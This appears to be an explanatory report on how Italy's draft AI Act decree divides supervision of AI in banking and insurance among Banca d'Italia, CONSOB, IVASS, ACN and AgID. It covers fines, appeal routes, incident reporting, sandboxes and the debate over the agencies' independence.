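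The draft decree halves the limits on fines for individuals who themselves have duties under the AI Act, such as an insurance agent who works as a sole trader. If the agent has a turnover of €200,000 and also benefits from the rule for small firms, the maximum fine for a deployer's breach is €500. According to the explanatory report, the decree does not provide for fines on a company's officers or shareholders, so Banca d'Italia could not use it to fine a bank's head of credit.

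These are maximum amounts. The actual fine depends on the criteria in Article 99(7) of the AI Act, which include how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, whether it was deliberate and whether the firm cooperated. Earlier fines for the same conduct also count, for example if the data protection authority has already fined the bank over the same score. The draft also distinguishes breaches of substantive duties, such as using biased training data, from breaches of formal ones, such as leaving a date out of the documentation.

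### From charges to appeal

Article 24 of the draft requires each financial supervisor to use its own sector's penalty procedure. Banca d'Italia follows Article 145 of the banking law. It sends the bank written charges, considers the bank's defence and issues a reasoned decision, which the bank can appeal to the Court of Appeal in Rome. IVASS follows Articles 311-septies and 324-octies of the insurance code.

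CONSOB follows Article 195 of the securities law, which the July 2026 reform replaced. It must bring charges within 180 days of establishing the breach, or 360 if the firm is based abroad. The period starts once CONSOB has enough evidence to support the charges. The firm then has 30 days to reply, submit evidence and ask for a hearing. CONSOB must keep the investigation separate from the decision.

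The reform also affects where a firm appeals. The regional administrative court in Milan hears appeals against fines under the securities law. A firm fined under another law that uses the Article 195 procedure, as the draft AI decree does, appeals to the court of appeal where it has its seat. It has 30 days to appeal, or 60 if it is abroad, and must pay the fine in the meantime unless the court suspends it for serious reasons.

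All three supervisors publish an extract of each decision on their websites and note any appeal. They leave out the firm's name if publication would cause disproportionate harm, endanger cybersecurity or disrupt a criminal investigation. A firm cannot end a case early by paying a reduced amount, because the draft excludes the general Italian rule that allows this. Each sector's own law determines where the money from fines goes.

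### Action before December 2027

The financial supervisors can't fine anyone for breaching the high-risk duties until those duties apply. ACN is responsible for the transparency duties for chatbots and AI-generated content, which *AI Act dal 2 agosto 2026, obblighi in vigore e rinvii* (Fabi, 2026) lists among the rules in force from August 2026.

It is less clear whether any of the three supervisors has started writing implementing rules. The decree has been in force for only a few weeks, and the June draft sets no deadline for these rules. Banks and insurers will need them well before December 2027 to prepare their documentation in the form their supervisor expects.

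Banca d'Italia has some preparation, since four of its representatives sat on the advisory group for the April 2026 OECD report by Nassr and colleagues, alongside one from the European Commission's reform department. Extra staff may be harder to get. Governo italiano's *Relazione tecnica* (2026), the financial note to the June draft, states that the decree creates no new costs for the public finances, so the supervisors will have to use their existing budgets to find people who can test a credit-scoring model.

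## How the financial supervisors work with ACN and AgID

In the credit-scoring case, Banca d'Italia investigates the bank and decides on the fine, and ACN has no say in either. Banca d'Italia must still share information with ACN, notify it of the fine, and tell the European Central Bank (ECB) about anything that could matter for supervising the bank. If the problem is with the bank's chatbot instead, ACN investigates and Banca d'Italia helps.

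Most of these contacts come under Articles 7, 9 and 12 of the draft decree. According to Studio Cataldi, the rules on the authorities are still in Articles 4 to 12 of the final decree, so these three article numbers have probably not changed, though later ones may have. The table separates duties from options, following the explanatory report in the Senato della Repubblica file.

| Draft article | Duties | Options |
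|---|---|---|
| 7 | AgID, ACN and the financial supervisors sign agreements on sharing information and responding to serious incidents | Agreements with universities and research bodies |
| 9 | ACN and the financial supervisors collaborate on financial institutions' other AI systems | A formal agreement on how they do so |
| 12 | The supervisors attend the Coordination Committee on their own matters; ACN and AgID inform it of agreements | Common guidance from the Committee |
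| 24 | The supervisors notify ACN of their fines | None |
| 30 | The supervisors attend meetings on financial projects in the AI sandbox | A financial institution chooses between two sandboxes |

### Sharing information and responding to incidents

Article 7(1) of the draft applies to AgID and to every "national market surveillance authority". The copy of the draft on Certifico, a technical regulation website, defines that term to include Banca d'Italia, CONSOB and IVASS, so they must sign agreements too. The agreements are meant to give each authority the data it needs promptly and in full, and to set up a rapid response to serious incidents.

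Under the AI Act, a serious incident can be physical harm or damage, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. If the bank discovers that its own model illegally discriminates against some applicants, it must report this to Banca d'Italia, normally within 15 days. Banca d'Italia then has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must also inform the Commission and the public bodies that protect fundamental rights.

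An agreement with ACN matters more if the bank bought the model from a vendor, because the vendor reports the incident to ACN while Banca d'Italia deals with the bank. ACN can find out how the vendor designed the software, and Banca d'Italia can find out which other lenders use it. Unless they exchange this information quickly, a dozen lenders could go on using a model that one authority already knows to be faulty.

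It is not clear whether the authorities have signed any of these agreements. The explanatory report mentions no deadline for them. Until an agreement provides otherwise, a firm with duties to both authorities should report to both.

Article 34 of the draft lets the authorities exchange information despite their duty of official secrecy, if they respect data protection law and share no more than necessary. It may not cover everything Banca d'Italia knows about a bank, because EU banking law has its own secrecy rules for supervisors, which an Italian decree cannot relax. The agreement with ACN will probably have to distinguish between information Banca d'Italia gets from AI Act inspections and information it gets from ordinary banking supervision.

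Article 7(5) also requires the AI authorities and the financial supervisors to coordinate with the data protection authority, which may be examining the same credit score. Article 17(4) requires the financial supervisors to sign a protocol with the Guardia di finanza on exchanging information about economic and financial offences.

### Helping ACN with a bank's other systems

Article 9(1) requires ACN and the financial supervisors to collaborate on the AI systems of financial institutions that fall outside Article 74(6). The explanatory report mostly discusses systems that are not high-risk, but its description of Article 9(1) also fits a high-risk system such as a bank's recruitment tool.

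ACN keeps the powers over these systems, and the supervisors contribute what they know about the firms. If ACN examines a bank's fraud-detection system after customers complain about blocked cards, Banca d'Italia may already know who supplied the system and whether the bank has had similar failures. But it cannot use its AI Act powers to inspect the system on ACN's behalf. ACN can ask the Guardia di finanza for help with an inspection.

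According to the explanatory report, Article 8(6) has the business ministry convene a technical panel when ACN and a product regulator disagree about AI in regulated products. The report describes no such procedure for a dispute between ACN and a financial supervisor over which of them is responsible. Yet finance has the harder borderline cases, such as a bank that denies its system is high-risk or an insurer whose pricing may amount to social scoring. The authorities would do well to settle these cases in their agreements before a firm can exploit the gap.

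### The Coordination Committee

Under Article 20(3) of Law 132/2025, the Coordination Committee's three regular members are the directors general of ACN and AgID and the head of the digital transformation department at the Prime Minister's office. Top representatives of Banca d'Italia, CONSOB and IVASS take part only when the Committee deals with matters within their competence. Article 12(1) of the draft repeats this condition.

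Neither the law nor the explanatory report specifies who decides whether a matter qualifies. Rules on credit scoring clearly qualify, but it is less certain that guidance on customer chatbots, which ACN supervises, does. It would be better to invite the financial supervisors whenever a decision would affect many of their firms, since Article 9 already requires them to collaborate on those systems.

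The Committee coordinates but doesn't supervise anyone. Article 12(2) lets it give common guidance on the agreements and on the guidelines that the authorities publish, and nothing in the explanatory report suggests that this guidance binds the financial supervisors. ACN and AgID must inform the Committee when they sign an agreement, and also when they open negotiations on one under Article 7. The explanatory report places this duty on the two agencies alone, so an agreement between Banca d'Italia and IVASS would not trigger it. (Those two hardly need one, since the director general of Banca d'Italia is also the president of IVASS.)

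### Reporting fines to ACN

Article 24(8) of the draft requires the financial supervisors, AgID and the data protection authority to inform ACN of the penalties they impose. ACN needs the information because Article 99(11) of the AI Act requires each member state to report its fines, and any related court proceedings, to the Commission every year. ACN sends the report as Italy's single point of contact.

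If Banca d'Italia fines a bank and the bank appeals, ACN needs to know about both, but it cannot change the amount of the fine or reopen the case. The supervisors will probably have almost nothing to report until the duties for high-risk AI systems start.

### Reporting to the European Central Bank

The ECB directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, including Italy's, but it is not a market surveillance authority for AI. Article 74(7) of the AI Act keeps it informed by requiring authorities that carry out market surveillance of banks in the Single Supervisory Mechanism to report to it, "without delay", any information that may be of interest for its prudential tasks, which concern the safety and soundness of banks.

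In Italy this duty falls on Banca d'Italia, because CONSOB and IVASS do not supervise banks under the EU's banking directive. Banca d'Italia must report any information that may interest the ECB, with no minimum level of seriousness and no need to prove that the bank is in danger. If the biased model also misjudges how many borrowers will default, the bank may be holding too little capital against its loans, and Banca d'Italia must report that. A missing date in the model's documentation would not normally need to be reported.

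The article also covers smaller Italian banks. The ECB does not supervise them directly, but they belong to the common system, in which it oversees how national authorities supervise them. A flaw in scoring software that dozens of small banks share could therefore be reportable, even if none of them is important on its own.

Article 74(7) does not clearly cover what ACN finds. ACN might discover, for example, that a bank's model for lending to companies is unreliable, which could matter more to the ECB than a fault in consumer scoring. Article 9(5) of the draft helps by requiring the market surveillance authorities to collaborate and exchange information with the other European and national authorities that supervise financial institutions, a description that fits the ECB. It may also help COVIP, the pension fund supervisor, obtain information, at least about pension products that banks and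 insurers run.

### AgID and the two sandboxes

AgID has little reason to contact the financial supervisors about an ordinary case, because credit scoring and insurance pricing need no certifier. It must still sign the agreements under Article 7, and Article 13(6) of the draft encourages it to work with the market surveillance authorities. Its main practical contact with the financial supervisors is through sandboxes, and Italy now has two sandbox schemes that a bank might use.

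**The national AI sandbox.** AgID and ACN jointly run the "Spazio di sperimentazione italiano per l'IA", which Article 26 of the draft establishes. The Coordination Committee sets the sandbox's strategy and the order for selecting providers. An operational group, with an equal number of members from each agency, checks applications, chooses projects and monitors the tests. Small firms and start-ups have priority.

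The **FinTech sandbox** dates from the 2019 decree-law that Law 132/2025 leaves in place. Firms can test new financial services for up to 18 months, and the supervisors can relax some of their own rules for the test. The FinTech Committee, whose secretariat is at the Treasury, coordinates the scheme. AgID and the three supervisors are already permanent members, and Article 33 of the draft adds ACN.

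Article 30(4) lets a financial institution use either sandbox, depending on the nature and purpose of the test. A bank unsure how to check its scoring model for bias would choose the AI sandbox, which tests systems against the AI Act's requirements. A lender whose new service conflicts with a financial supervisor's rules needs the FinTech sandbox, because AgID and ACN cannot waive those rules.

The financial supervisors attend the operational group's meetings on financial projects in the AI sandbox, for matters within their competence. This matters because Article 57 of the AI Act bars authorities from fining a participant for breaches of the Act if it follows the test plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. If AgID and ACN approved a weak test of a credit-scoring model, Banca d'Italia might later be unable to fine the bank for breaches of the Act during the test.

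The supervisors have more influence over how the two schemes fit together. Article 30(5) leaves this to a decree of the Prime Minister. AgID and ACN propose the decree, the financial supervisors must agree to it, and the economy ministry only has to be consulted. Until the decree exists, a bank should ask its supervisor which sandbox to use before applying.

### Cybersecurity as a working precedent

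The same authorities already share responsibility for financial firms' cybersecurity. Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Decreto legislativo 10 marzo 2025, n. 23* (2025) adapts Italian law to the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU regulation on IT security in finance. Banca d'Italia, CONSOB, IVASS and COVIP enforce DORA for the firms they supervise, while ACN is the national authority for cybersecurity in general.

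When a cyberattack seriously disrupts a payment firm, the firm reports it to Banca d'Italia under DORA. DORA also requires supervisors to pass details of major incidents to the national cybersecurity authorities, which in Italy means ACN. For the largest banks, the report also goes to the ECB. The agreements under Article 7 could follow the same sequence, with the financial supervisor receiving the report and informing ACN soon afterwards.

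The precedent has limits because DORA gives the financial supervisors much broader responsibilities than the AI Act does. DORA covers a firm's IT systems generally, so a bank can report a security failure in its chatbot to the same supervisor as a failure in its payment system. Under the AI Act, by contrast, ACN supervises most of the bank's AI systems.

In July 2026, Banca d'Italia used its existing role to respond to advanced AI models. In its *Comunicazione al mercato* (2026), it asked the firms it supervises directly to strengthen their risk management and the security of their IT systems. The notice concerned digital resilience, so the limits in Article 74(6) did not prevent it. The request applies to all of a bank's systems, not only its credit-scoring model.

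On 9 October 2026, Banca d'Italia held a seminar in Rome on digital operational resilience and advanced AI models. Its *Seminario sulla resilienza operativa digitale e modelli avanzati di intelligenza artificiale* (2026) describes the joint participation in the seminar as a first. The seminar is evidence of contact on AI and security, but it does not replace the agreements that Article 7 requires.

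### The dispute over independence

Critics object that ACN and AgID are government agencies. The Prime Minister appoints and can dismiss ACN's director general, and the Prime Minister or a delegated minister supervises AgID. In March 2024, Pasquale Stanzione, president of the data protection authority, told Parliament and the government that his own authority had the competence and independence the role required, but Parliament chose the two agencies.

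Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". This is weaker than the standard for data protection authorities, which must act with "complete independence" and may not take instructions from anyone. The AI Act extends the stricter standard only to certain sensitive uses, such as policing, border control and justice, and the draft decree assigns those to the data protection authority. Italy's choice of ACN for other uses is therefore probably lawful, as long as ministers do not interfere in its cases.

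In the explanatory report, the government justifies choosing ACN by saying that the agency has competent departments and that the new tasks fit its existing work. That reasonably answers doubts about ACN's skills, but it does not address political pressure. For example, the state controls Poste Italiane, whose Bancoposta business counts as a financial institution. If Bancoposta's chatbot misled customers, ACN, an agency under the Prime Minister, would have to investigate a company that the government has an interest in protecting.

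The objection is much weaker for consumer credit scoring and life insurance pricing, where Banca d'Italia and IVASS make the decisions. Their independence could still suffer if the Coordination Committee, whose regular members all come from the government side, treated its guidance as instructions. The supervisors should be free to depart from the guidance in individual cases.

### Money and staff

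None of the five authorities receives new funding. Banca d'Italia has its own budget, which EU law protects, while CONSOB and IVASS are funded mainly by contributions from the firms they supervise. Banks and insurers may therefore pay for AI supervision through higher contributions.

ACN depends on annual state funding, which has grown steadily since the agency was created in 2021. According to the Italian government's financial note, its authorised staff can reach 669 in 2026. This figure covers all of ACN's cybersecurity work and does not show how many people will supervise AI.

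The government's account of AgID's staffing is inconsistent. The explanatory report cites "persistenti carenze di organico" (persistent staff shortages) to justify giving AgID the money from its fines. The financial note in the same Senato della Repubblica file states that AgID can manage by reassigning its existing specialists. The note also bases AgID's new tasks on the 2021 decree-law that created ACN, apparently by mistake. For banks and insurers, the main risk from the shortages is slower admission to the national sandbox.

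ACN keeps the fines it imposes, and Article 25 of the draft requires it to spend them first on its supervisory work. This helps an agency with many new tasks and no new funding, but it gives ACN a financial reason to prefer a fine to a corrective order.
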